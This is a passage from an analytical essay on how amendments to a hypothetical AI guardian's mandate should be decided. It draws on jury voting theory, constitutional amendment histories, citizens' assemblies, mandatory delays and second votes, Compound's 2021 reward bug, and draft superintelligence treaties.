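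Peter Coughlan replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that real juries can talk before they vote, and that a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal. He found that with either addition, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions, and that unanimity then works better than any other rule. A guardian's amendment rule could let delegates share what they know through a non-binding vote before the binding one. This works best when delegates want similar things, because a delegate who profits from the ban has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Feddersen later told Susannah Chen (2002) that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

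Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested these ideas in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Seven of the ten balls in one jar were red, seven of the ten in the other were blue, and each person privately saw one ball. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some held a straw poll first.

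Under unanimity without a straw poll, people whose ball pointed to "innocent" still voted to convict about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The theory predicted 31 and 65 per cent. People did vote strategically, but the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. One likely reason is that a single careless or stubborn "no" prevents a unanimous conviction. If lifting a ban required unanimity, a single such vote would also keep a safe technology banned.

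A guardian eliminates the opposite problem, in which one actor's approval is enough for a step to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them wrongly decides it is worth taking. If 193 governments could each release catastrophic machines, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking them safe, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one release.

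Giving every government a veto creates the same problem in reverse. If the machines are safe and each government has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking them dangerous, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will veto them. If up to five governments can be outvoted, the chance of wrongly blocking the machines falls to about 1.4 per cent. Several arms-control treaties nevertheless require consensus, which gives every member a veto.

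### What demanding rules have done in practice

The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, allowed amendments only if every state legislature agreed. Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 helped defeat a 5 per cent import duty that most other states had accepted, and no amendment ever passed. The states got around the rule by adopting a new constitution, which took effect once nine of them had ratified it, but a guardian that faithfully enforced its amendment rule would not allow such a workaround.

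Amending Australia's constitution requires a double majority, meaning a majority of voters nationally and majorities in at least four of the six states. Between 1906 and 2023 Australians voted on 45 proposals and approved 8, the last of them in 1977. Only 5 of the 37 defeated proposals won a national majority and failed for lack of state majorities. The other 32 did not win a national majority. One of the five, a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time, won 62 per cent of the national vote but majorities in only three states.

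No proposal to amend Australia's constitution has succeeded without support from both main parties. If many voters follow their party's advice, millions of ballots may reflect only a few independent opinions. The results suggest that voters follow this advice but don't prove it, because the parties may also avoid supporting proposals they expect voters to dislike.

Amending the UN Charter requires a vote of two thirds of the members of the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which therefore has a veto. Amendments took effect in 1965, 1968 and 1973, and all of them changed the size of councils or the number of votes needed. Permanent members have not always blocked changes they at first declined to support. Only one of the five voted in favour when the General Assembly decided in 1963 to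 enlarge the Security Council, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. No amendment has taken effect since 1973, despite decades of proposals to change the Security Council again.

These cases don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the formal rule. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Donald Lutz, 1994) scored the difficulty of amendment procedures in the American states and in a range of countries. It found that constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments and longer constitutions had more.

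Ginsburg and Melton (2015) found in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* that a country's amendment procedure predicted constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured amendment culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. In their data, higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments. The only procedural measure associated with fewer amendments, as expected, was the number of bodies that had to approve them.

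A serious problem with this way of measuring culture is that a low rate of amendment under the old constitution could be an effect of the amendment rule, which countries often keep when they replace their constitutions. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that, on Ginsburg and Melton's measure, the United States has a fossilised amendment culture because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required unanimity, and that formal rule explains the lack of amendments at least as well as culture does.

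The formal rule would probably matter more for a guardian than for a constitution. When a constitution is hard to amend, judges can reinterpret it and politicians can work around it, but they could do neither with a guardian's mandate. These studies also count amendments without testing whether they were mistakes, so they give little guidance on whether a threshold of 64 or 75 per cent would be safer. Culture could still be important. People would have no earlier mandate from which to inherit an attitude to amendment, and if they formed a habit of voting no in the first few decades, it might outlast the reasons for it.

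## Citizens' assemblies as proposers of amendments

Voters can only accept or reject the amendments put to them, whatever majority the rule requires, so it matters who writes the proposals. One option is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question for weeks or months and then recommend an answer.

Suppose the mandate bans self-copying machines by setting their limit at zero, while the deciding voters would ideally allow 100 and always prefer a limit closer to that number. A company that wants as many machines as possible could propose 199 and win, because 199 is closer to 100 than zero is. If only a mining firm that feared the competition could make proposals, it would make none, and the ban would stay. An assembly whose members resembled the voters would probably propose about 100. The result can therefore depend on who makes the proposal, even when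 the voters and the voting rule stay the same. The worse the existing limit is for voters, the further a self-interested proposer can move the new limit from what they want and still win.

Governments usually control which amendments get proposed, and they seldom propose ones that would weaken their own power. Specialists know more about the technology, but many of them share the same training and employers, so they can easily make the same mistakes. Members of a citizens' assembly don't face re-election, and lobbyists can't court them in advance because nobody knows who they will be until they are drawn by lot. But the assembly disbands afterwards, and voters can't punish its members for a bad proposal.

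### How an assembly reaches a proposal

International IDEA's *Amazonian climate deliberation* divides an assembly's work into learning, deliberation and decision making. An amendment procedure also needs a lottery beforehand and a way to pass on the result afterwards.

Theorists suggested a global assembly in 2011 (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025), and organisers held the first one, on climate change, in 2021. They first chose places by lottery, using NASA data on population density, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, favouring crowded areas but with a cap to limit the largest countries. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States and none in the Pacific islands. This evaluation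 is not fully independent, since Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.

Local organisations then recruited candidates near each point, 675 in all, and a second lottery chose one person per point. This lottery was stratified so that the members matched the world's population in gender, age, education and whether they considered climate change a global crisis. Without stratification, a lottery for 100 places would give one sex 60 or more places about 6 per cent of the time.

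Stratification balances an assembly only on the traits that organisers think of, and they have to decide whether to match the population or give some groups extra seats. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies* (2026) reports that people trust climate assemblies more when those most affected have a bigger say. That gives little guidance for an assembly on self-copying machines, because the machines would affect everyone if catastrophic but mainly certain industries if safe.

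The 2021 lottery was also less random in practice than it was designed to be. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, but Curato and colleagues found that some recruiters had invited friends, colleagues or friends' relatives. The pandemic prevented door-to-door recruitment in many places, and one recruiter in Latin America considered it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. If people who work with charities are more likely to know a recruiter, their opinions will be overrepresented even if the algorithm balances ages and incomes.

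The members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks listening to experts and talking, mostly in online groups of four to six. A facilitator led each group and a notetaker recorded its views. Editors combined the notes into text for all the members to evaluate. The members presented the resulting declaration at the UN climate conference COP26.

Discussion can change members' minds considerably. A second global assembly, on food and climate, brought together 105 people for 14 three-hour online sessions between January and March 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, and that each of the 22 final recommendations won at least 85 per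 cent support. Its author, Rich Wilson, works for the Iswe Foundation, which campaigns for such assemblies. He says nobody engineered the shift, but he mentions no comparison group, and a one-sided choice of witnesses could also have produced it.

Earlier studies found that deliberation can either narrow disagreements or make groups more extreme. In a 2019 project called America in One Room, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend. Compared with similar people who stayed at home, the Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on many of the most divisive policies. But when David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked small groups of like-minded people in Colorado to discuss climate change and other disputed issues, the groups became more extreme. Unlike the Colorado study, Fishkin's project used mixed groups, moderators and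 balanced briefings. An assembly deciding whether to propose lifting a ban would need all three, though its members might still agree on the wrong decision.

The final vote works better if organisers split a large question into smaller ones. In 2017 an Irish assembly voted on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion in a series of ballots. In the first, 87 per cent of members voted against keeping the clause as it was. In later ballots they chose what should replace it, and 64 per cent voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. An assembly on self-copying machines could vote first on whether to loosen the ban, then on how many machines to allow and where.

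### What became of earlier proposals

In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens and a chair to recommend a system for electing its legislature. A lottery chose a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, and the organisers added two Indigenous members. The assembly voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation, and the government put it to a referendum, as it had promised before the assembly met. In May 2005 the proposal won majorities in 77 districts and 57.7 per cent of the vote, but it needed 60 per cent to pass. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.1 per cent of voters supported the same system.

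Support fell by almost 19 points in four years although the proposal had barely changed, so a near miss is weak evidence that a proposal will pass next time, or that it should. If voters' views of a guardian's ban were this unstable, whoever chose the date of the vote could decide the outcome.

The Irish assembly of 2016–18, with 99 members and a chair, had more success. A parliamentary committee studied its recommendations on abortion, the government drafted an amendment, and 66.4 per cent of voters approved it in May 2018. This was close to the 64 per cent in the assembly's own vote, but the two votes asked different questions, and opinion polls had already found support for change. The assembly may have helped most by giving politicians a proposal they had been afraid to make themselves.

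Two more Irish amendments failed in March 2024, with 67.7 per cent voting against a wider definition of the family and 73.9 per cent against new wording on care. Both came from a later assembly on gender equality, but the government had rewritten its recommendations. For example, the assembly wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care, while the government proposed that the state would "strive" to support it. Some opponents thought the government's wording too weak, and others objected to the changes altogether, so the results don't show whether the assembly's own wording would have passed.

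In Iceland, a proposal never reached a final vote in parliament. In 2010, about 950 people, most of them drawn by lot, met for a day to discuss what a new constitution should contain. A council of 25, not drawn by lot, then wrote a draft. Parliament had appointed its members, almost all of whom had won seats in an election that the Supreme Court annulled. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. Only parliament could adopt it, though, and the session ended in spring 2013 without a final vote.

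An amendment rule could prevent this by requiring the deciding body to vote on the assembly's proposal by a fixed date. The rule would also need to specify who writes the final text. Lawyers and engineers should probably do so, because a guardian would enforce a badly drafted exemption exactly as written. If assembly members then had to approve the text before the vote, a government could not quietly rewrite it as Ireland's did.

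The global assembly of 2021 had no such guarantee. Its organisers connected it to COP26 in the hope of influencing governments, but delegates could listen to its declaration without changing how they negotiated. Curato and colleagues found that the assembly struggled to shape international negotiations or policy.

### Assemblies for AI

Several people proposed similar bodies for AI in 2026. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang compare AI companies and governments to hunters pursuing a stag. The hunters will catch it if they all cooperate, but each may chase a hare instead if he thinks the others will. Landemore and Tang argue that a slowdown needs some means of verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. They call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity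 and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

Under a guardian nobody could break a ban, so an assembly would not be needed to reassure each party that the others would comply. Its independence would still be useful, because a government or company that controlled the proposals could keep a ban in place for its own benefit.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described how the public might write a constitution for AI. AI models would first consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss it with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gains influence as people invoke it.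 A guardian's mandate, by contrast, would take full effect at once, so a global assembly could not leave a vague passage for later generations to work out.

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance is a campaign to connect public assemblies with international bodies. Its white paper appeared on 6 July 2026, at the opening of a UN dialogue on AI (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). According to Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign wants governance bodies to create "docking points" where they hear, consider and engage with assemblies' conclusions. This would give assemblies less power than a right to put proposals to a vote. A body that ignored COP26's visitors could also ignore conclusions presented at a docking point, unless it had a duty to decide on them.

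*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing an amendment rule. It would let citizens propose provisions for an AI model's constitution and contest existing ones, while a committee of citizens and developers decides. If a disagreement about values persists after informed discussion and divides whole groups of people, the constitution would record the minority's wording alongside the main text. Disputes that evidence could settle would not qualify. A guardian can't obey two versions of a ban, but an assembly could send voters a minority version along with its main proposal, which would give future reformers a text to start from.

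Beltoft and colleagues tested their procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the seats went to developers, whom they assumed to be honest, and a lottery filled the rest. In the attack that did the most damage, dishonest citizens proposed harmful provisions. In at least 95 per cent of runs, these provisions still made up at most a tenth of the constitution, as long as no more than 55 per cent of citizens were dishonest.

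This result depends heavily on the honest developers. When at least three quarters of citizens were dishonest, the typical constitution consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions if developers held a quarter of the seats or none, but contained almost none if they held three quarters. The simulation also assumes that each honest member judges a proposal correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On that assumption, a fully honest committee would approve a given harmful proposal less than once in a hundred million votes, but real members who had heard the same mistaken expert would do much worse.

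The simulation's results on delay are more useful for a guardian. The committee could review 20 items per round, but citizens made 20 proposals per round and also challenged existing provisions. Even with no dishonest citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and only 77 per cent of harmless proposals had entered the constitution. Attackers could make the queue much longer with false challenges. If anyone could ask an assembly to consider loosening a ban, opponents of a safe technology could keep it banned by flooding the assembly with other requests. Requiring signatures from several countries would slow them down, but it would also favour organised groups.

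### Objections to an assembly

A random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. If 60 per cent of humanity would favour a proposal after studying it, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that fewer than half of the members would favour it. If 52 per cent would, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. An assembly of 1,000 would have a standard error of only 1.6 points, but in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the organisers of the 2026 assembly defend a membership of around 100 by arguing that smaller groups have better conversations.

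The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using AI tools to summarise contributions from far more people. But people who choose to contribute are not a random sample, and the tools can distort what they say. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. Sampling error matters less if the assembly only proposes amendments, since voters can reject unpopular ones.

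Members would probably find it harder to judge rare catastrophes. The highest acceptable probability of danger could be as low as one in a million, and nobody can learn to distinguish that from one in ten thousand by listening to 68 hours of testimony. The British Columbian and Irish assemblies dealt with complicated subjects, but neither had to estimate the probability of something that had never happened.

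Defenders of assemblies can reply that members need only decide how much risk is acceptable, perhaps even before anyone asks to lift a particular ban. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends something similar for emergencies, with an assembly setting bounds in advance and officials acting within them. But specialists would still estimate the risk. They would keep most of the power to cause a wrongful release, because members who set a limit of one in a million can't check whether an estimate of one in two million is right.

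The choice of specialists therefore matters a great deal, and organisers usually make it. In the 2021 assembly, 32 of the 100 members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues heard no climate denial in the discussions they studied. They also heard no radical criticism of economic growth, and suggest that the expert committee's choice of evidence may be why. Members often treated the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers. The experts' testimony was recorded, so members had little chance to question it.

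Some of this can be fixed. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each choose half the witnesses, and members could summon others and question them live. A stronger safeguard would be to hold two assemblies with separate organisers and witnesses, and send a proposal to the voters only if both supported it. Even this would fail if all experts relied on the same faulty simulation.

The members of a world assembly also don't all speak the same language. The 2021 assembly used English as its shared language, and Curato and colleagues found that uneven translation may have prevented some members from fully expressing their views. Poor internet connections and power cuts also kept some members from taking part fully. The 2026 assembly gave each member a local host who helped with translation, and sorted working groups by time zone. Translation software might help more by, say, 2040, but if every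 member relied on the same program, one mistranslated term could mislead them all.

The lack of a shared public may be harder to fix. Surveys by Fred Cutler and colleagues during British Columbia's referendum found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal. Most people have probably never heard of either global assembly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Landemore's plan would partly address this by holding local and national assemblies first, so that people could follow the debate in their own language. This would take years, but that matters less for amending a permanent ban than for slowing down AI companies in 2026.

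### Proposing, blocking and deciding

An assembly could have the right to propose amendments, to block them, or to decide on them alone. If it is the only body that may propose amendments, it can also block any change by not proposing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assembly, a council of governments and the world's voters each have a 10 per cent chance of favouring the release of a catastrophic technology and a 70 per cent chance of favouring the release of a safe one. If they judge independently, the assembly's role makes a large difference.

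| Assembly's role | Chance of releasing a catastrophic technology | Chance of releasing a safe technology |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly or the governments may propose, and voters decide | 1.9% | 64% |
| Only the assembly may propose, and voters decide | 1% | 49% |
| The assembly decides alone | 10% | 70% |

If governments could already propose amendments, letting the assembly propose them too would raise the chance of releasing a safe technology from 49 to 64 per cent. It would also almost double the chance of a wrongful release, from 1 to 1.9 per cent. Requiring the assembly's agreement to governments' proposals would instead cut the chance of a wrongful release to 0.1 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of releasing a safe technology to 34 per cent. For machines that might kill everyone, the right to block looks more valuable than the right to propose. For technologies that could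 do only limited damage, wrongly keeping a ban may be the bigger worry, and a second proposer would help.

An assembly that decides alone is faster, and its members would know more about the question than most voters. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a modest version for the United States. A hundred randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after three months of briefing, and would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts submitted by others. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. It could refuse and forgo those contracts, but nobody could opt out of a guardian's mandate. If such an assembly could amend the mandate alone, anyone who bribed or threatened 51 members could release a catastrophic technology everywhere, and a two-year term would give them plenty of time to try.

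A referendum after the assembly's vote protects against this only if voters make up their own minds. If they always followed the assembly's recommendation, the chance of a wrongful release in the second row of the table would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the same as without a referendum.

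## Mandatory delays and second votes

A referendum held right after an assembly's vote may just repeat the assembly's mistake. A delay between decisions can make the later one more independent, and an amendment rule can create this delay in three ways.

A mandatory delay is a waiting period between the approval of a change and the day it takes effect. If people voted in 2050 to lift the ban on self-copying machines and the guardian kept enforcing it until 2055, researchers would have five years to find a reason to cancel the change. The delay makes wrongly releasing a dangerous technology less likely only if someone has the power to cancel the change and learns something that makes them use it. Otherwise, it only postpones any catastrophe by five years.

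A second vote by a newly chosen body also makes wrongful release less likely. It differs from a waiting period mainly in what happens by default. The ban ends if nobody acts during a waiting period, but it stays if a second vote fails or never takes place.

A minimum interval before a failed proposal may return limits how many votes people can hold in a century. This reduces the risk that builds up over repeated votes, though it does not make any single vote more accurate.

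All three also prolong wrongful retention, because safe machines stay banned for longer.

### When a waiting period is worth it

A delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of wrongful release, multiplied by the loss from catastrophic machines (L), is greater than the share of the gain from safe machines (B) that is lost while waiting.

Suppose L is 100 times B, and that after a careful vote there is still a 0.5 per cent chance that the machines are catastrophic. If they are, each year of research has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the danger, and people then cancel the change. If they are safe, each year of waiting loses 1 per cent of the benefit.

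The first year of delay cuts the chance of wrongful release by 0.2 percentage points. Multiplied by L, this reduction is worth 0.2B, about twenty times the 0.01B lost by waiting. The second year is worth only 0.12B, because researchers may already have found the danger during the first. The sixth is worth about 0.016B and the seventh about 0.009B, slightly less than the 0.01B lost. The best delay is therefore six years, which reduces the chance of wrongful release from 0.5 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

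This result depends heavily on how fast people learn. If a year of research had less than about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the danger, even a one-year delay would not be worthwhile. The same waiting period for every entry in the mandate would probably be too long for some technologies and too short for others.

The example also ignores false alarms. A one in five chance that a mistaken scare would permanently cancel the release of safe machines during the first year would wipe out that year's gain. The risk depends on who can cancel. If any single government could, false alarms would be common. If cancelling took two thirds of the vote, and two thirds had approved the change, about half of its supporters would have to change their minds.

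Most delays in existing constitutions are much shorter than six years, and they usually come before final approval. *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (Albert, 2016) gives several examples. Italy requires at least three months between each chamber's two debates on an amendment, and Australia requires at least two months between parliament's approval and the referendum. South Korea's president must put a proposal before the public for at least 20 days. These delays are long enough for people to read and argue about a proposal, but not to do much new research on a dangerous technology.

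### How much a second vote adds

Adrian Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, treats many features of lawmaking, such as the upper chamber of a parliament, as ways of getting a second opinion. He quotes the argument in *The Federalist* that the United States Senate could defend the people "against their own temporary errors and delusions". According to the article's abstract, he also argues that the Supreme Court should make binding law only by deciding the same way twice in a row.

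How much protection a second vote gives depends on whether it would go wrong for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each vote has probability p of approving the machines, and the correlation between the two votes is r. If r is 0 the votes are independent, and if r is 1 the second always repeats the first. The chance that both approve is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The table assumes that each vote has a 1 per cent chance of approving a catastrophic technology and a 70 per cent chance of approving a safe one. These rates are illustrative.

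| Correlation between the votes | Both approve a catastrophic technology | Both approve a safe technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 1% | 70% |

A second vote makes a wrongful release a hundred times less likely if the two votes are independent, but only about nine times less likely if their correlation is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second vote only halves the probability.

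Time for passions to cool can make the second vote more independent. If people lift the ban during a famine because they expect the banned machines to end it, they may judge the risk differently after a good harvest. Albert notes that Spain goes further and forbids anyone to start amending its constitution during a war or a state of emergency.

New voters can also help, but the benefit is limited because most people who vote in a referendum will still be voting five years later. Newly elected delegates may also belong to the same parties and consult the same advisers as their predecessors.

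New evidence is probably the most valuable, because time alone does not correct some mistakes. Suppose the 1 per cent chance of error consists of 0.8 percentage points from passing moods and 0.2 from a faulty simulation that everyone trusts. A second vote some years later would remove nearly all of the risk from moods but none of the risk from the simulation, leaving about 0.2 per cent. A third vote would hardly reduce this further, but an independent simulation might.

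A second vote can also make people careless in the first. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review*, a former university department head recalls that forms sent to many reviewers sometimes came back with glaring errors, because everyone assumed somebody else would read them closely. If errors in the two votes were independent, two votes would be no safer than one careful vote once carelessness raised each vote's error rate from 1 to 10 per cent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 2 per cent would be enough.

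### Sweden's two votes

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, amends the constitution by voting twice on identical wording, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the purpose is to give time for reflection and make sure people have thought through the consequences.

The procedure guarantees an election between the two votes, but not a long delay. On 4 November 2026, the newly elected Riksdag confirmed three sets of amendments that its predecessor had approved in June 2023, May 2024 and October 2025, as Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*. A week later it confirmed another amendment, first approved on 20 May 2026, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). The gap between votes therefore ranged from under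 six months to more than three years, depending on when in the electoral cycle the first vote fell. A guardian's amendment rule could prevent short gaps by requiring a minimum number of years between votes as well as a new body for the second vote.

The two Swedish votes are also far from independent. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi, 2025) explains that Swedish governments have traditionally sought broad support for amendments and have not pursued them if either the Social Democrats or the Moderates objected. An election changes how many seats each party has, but largely the same parties vote again. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that one of the amendments confirmed on 4 November, which makes the constitution harder to amend, passed by 284 votes to 61. The party totals in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026)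 imply that all 61 came from the Sweden Democrats, who had opposed this part of the reform since May 2025. The second vote therefore seems to have confirmed the parties' positions from before the election.

Voters in a general election also have many other issues to consider. Sweden partly addresses this by letting a third of the Riksdag's members call a referendum on a pending amendment, held on election day. The Sweden Democrats asked for one in October 2025, but the Riksdag voted against it. From April 2027, the second vote will need the support of two thirds of all members instead of a simple majority. This will make approval harder without making the second vote more independent of the first.

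Requiring identical wording stops anyone from slipping in a change that the first body never saw. But it also prevents the second body from repairing a fault found during the interval, and as Ruotsi points out, that body has to accept or reject the whole package. The Swedish reform combined the new amendment procedure with rules protecting judges, so nobody could confirm one without the other. If a proposal exempted both self-copying machines and an unrelated medicine from a guardian's mandate, a second body that had grown worried about the machines would have to reject the medicine too. Separate votes on each ban would avoid this.

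### How long approvals and rejections should last

If an amendment needs several approvals, the rule must specify how long the early ones stay valid. The United States Constitution sets no limit. In 1789 Congress proposed an amendment delaying any change to its members' pay until after an election. Six states had ratified it by 1792, and a seventh did so in 1873. Interest revived in 1978, and in 1992 Michigan supplied the last ratification needed, according to Albert. The proposal became the 27th Amendment, 202 years after Congress passed it.

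A rule about congressional pay was unlikely to do much harm, but Albert lists four other proposals that Congress passed without a deadline and that the states could apparently still ratify. One of them, the Corwin Amendment of 1861, would have protected slavery from abolition by Congress, and three states ratified it. The Supreme Court held in 1921 that ratification must come within a reasonable time, then in 1939 left Congress to decide what was reasonable. Congress has written a seven-year limit into most of its proposals since 1917.

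If approvals never lapse, brief support from different states at different times can add up to a supermajority, even if that many states never supported the change at once. Suppose lifting the ban requires 129 of 193 states, each state that has not yet approved has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, and no state can withdraw. Fewer than four states approve in a typical year, but after about 55 years two thirds of all states have approved, many on evidence that is by then decades old. If approvals lapsed after three years, only about 11 would be valid at any one time.

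Under Canada's general amendment procedure, an amendment cannot take effect until a year after the first resolution in favour, unless every province has already voted on it. Nor can it take effect more than three years after that resolution. A legislature can withdraw its approval in the meantime, as Newfoundland did after a change of government.

The Meech Lake Accord, a package of amendments that Canada's first ministers negotiated in 1987, lapsed partly because of the three-year deadline. Parliament and eight of the ten provinces, with almost 95 per cent of the population, approved the whole package, but the other two provinces did not do so in time. Some of the changes also required unanimity. It is disputed whether the deadline applied to those changes, and politicians could have voted on them separately. Albert thinks deadlines encourage brinkmanship, since anyone whose vote is still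 needed can demand more as time runs out. In a vote on a guardian's mandate, this might lead a doubtful government to approve a dangerous technology in return for an unrelated favour.

A rejection can also block new proposals for a fixed period. In Estonia, no one may propose an amendment on the same issue for one year after parliament or a referendum has rejected it. The "same issue" wording makes it harder to bring back a failed proposal with a trivial change. But a one-year interval would do little to protect a guardian's mandate, because it would still allow almost a hundred votes on an issue in a century.

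### Compound's faulty upgrade

People have little experience of delays that no official can waive, since a court or a government can usually find a way around a rule in an emergency. Compound, a lending service that runs as software on a blockchain, comes closer to having such a delay. People who hold its token, COMP, vote on changes, and the software makes the approved changes after a set delay. The designers wanted to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code, according to Blockworks, but the process also meant that any repair would take at least seven days.

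In September 2021, token holders voted 729,781 to none to change how the service paid out rewards, according to Compound. The change took effect on 29 September with a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, who founded the company that built the service, estimated that at worst the bug would expose 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million. He said nobody had controls to stop the payments, and any change would have to go through the seven-day process.

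The process included a unanimous vote and a waiting period, but nobody noticed the bug in time.

The delay on repairs did some harm, but it may also have prevented new problems. Within hours of the discovery, someone proposed turning off the rewards temporarily, and token holders supported this by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. The proposer cancelled it on 6 October, before it took effect, because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming the tokens.

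For a guardian, the same delay could be disastrous. If people wrongly lifted the ban and the number of machines doubled every day, one machine would become 128 during a seven-day wait to restore the ban. A delay that applies to every amendment makes the ban harder to lift, but it also slows the correction if lifting it was a mistake. Greece's constitution has a similar weakness, since it forbids any new revision for five years after the last one. The danger of a slow correction is a strong reason to let people tighten a guardian's mandate by a faster route. Compound's abandoned repair suggests that the fast route should begin by restoring the old ban word for word, because a new text written within hours could easily contain its own mistakes.

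## Rules that make tightening easy and loosening hard

Restoring an old ban quickly is part of a broader proposal to make a guardian's mandate easy to tighten and much harder to loosen. People can lift a mistaken ban on self-copying machines, though they go without the benefit until they do, but if they mistakenly allow catastrophic machines, there may be nobody left to restore the ban. On this argument, a simple majority might be enough to tighten the mandate, while loosening it would require a two-thirds vote, a long delay and a second vote.

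The argument assumes that people will undo a mistaken tightening. But a rule that makes loosening hard also makes mistaken bans last longer, so the more one-sided the rule, the less likely this assumption is to hold.

A very high bar for loosening restrictions can also make tightening them harder, whatever the formal rule requires. Suppose a type of machine would, if dangerous, cause a catastrophic loss 1,000 times as large as the yearly benefit it would bring if safe, and a ban would prevent that loss. If people would lift the ban after 30 days once they found the machines were safe, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 12,000. If a mistaken ban would last a century, the chance of danger has to be above about 9 per cent. Voters who expect bans to last therefore have good reason to reject an emergency ban that they would have accepted for a month.

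### Two drafts of a superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty with a fast route for urgent changes. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. A technical body would maintain this limit, and an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee it. The body's Director-General could change the limit at once if inaction would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it by consensus. Amendments to the treaty's main text would need the same consensus.

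Because the treaty requires consensus, either country can veto a lasting tightening as easily as a loosening. Scher and colleagues chose consensus to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but they also worried that overzealous people might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

In practice, this symmetry favours loosening, because a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken about 240 times as many. A country that wanted a looser limit would only have to veto every reduction. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms to slow this weakening.

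Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), acknowledges that its limits will have to fall over time and would have its parties review them at least once a year. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft therefore makes loosening harder through the evidence it requires rather than through the voting rule. A guardian's ban would make such a standard very hard to meet because it would prevent some of that evidence from being gathered.

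The emergency power in the MIRI draft can also be used to loosen limits. A Director-General who thought the world urgently needed a defensive AI system could raise the limit for 30 days, which might be long enough for an irreversible mistake. A guardian's amendment rule should let officials make emergency changes only to tighten limits.

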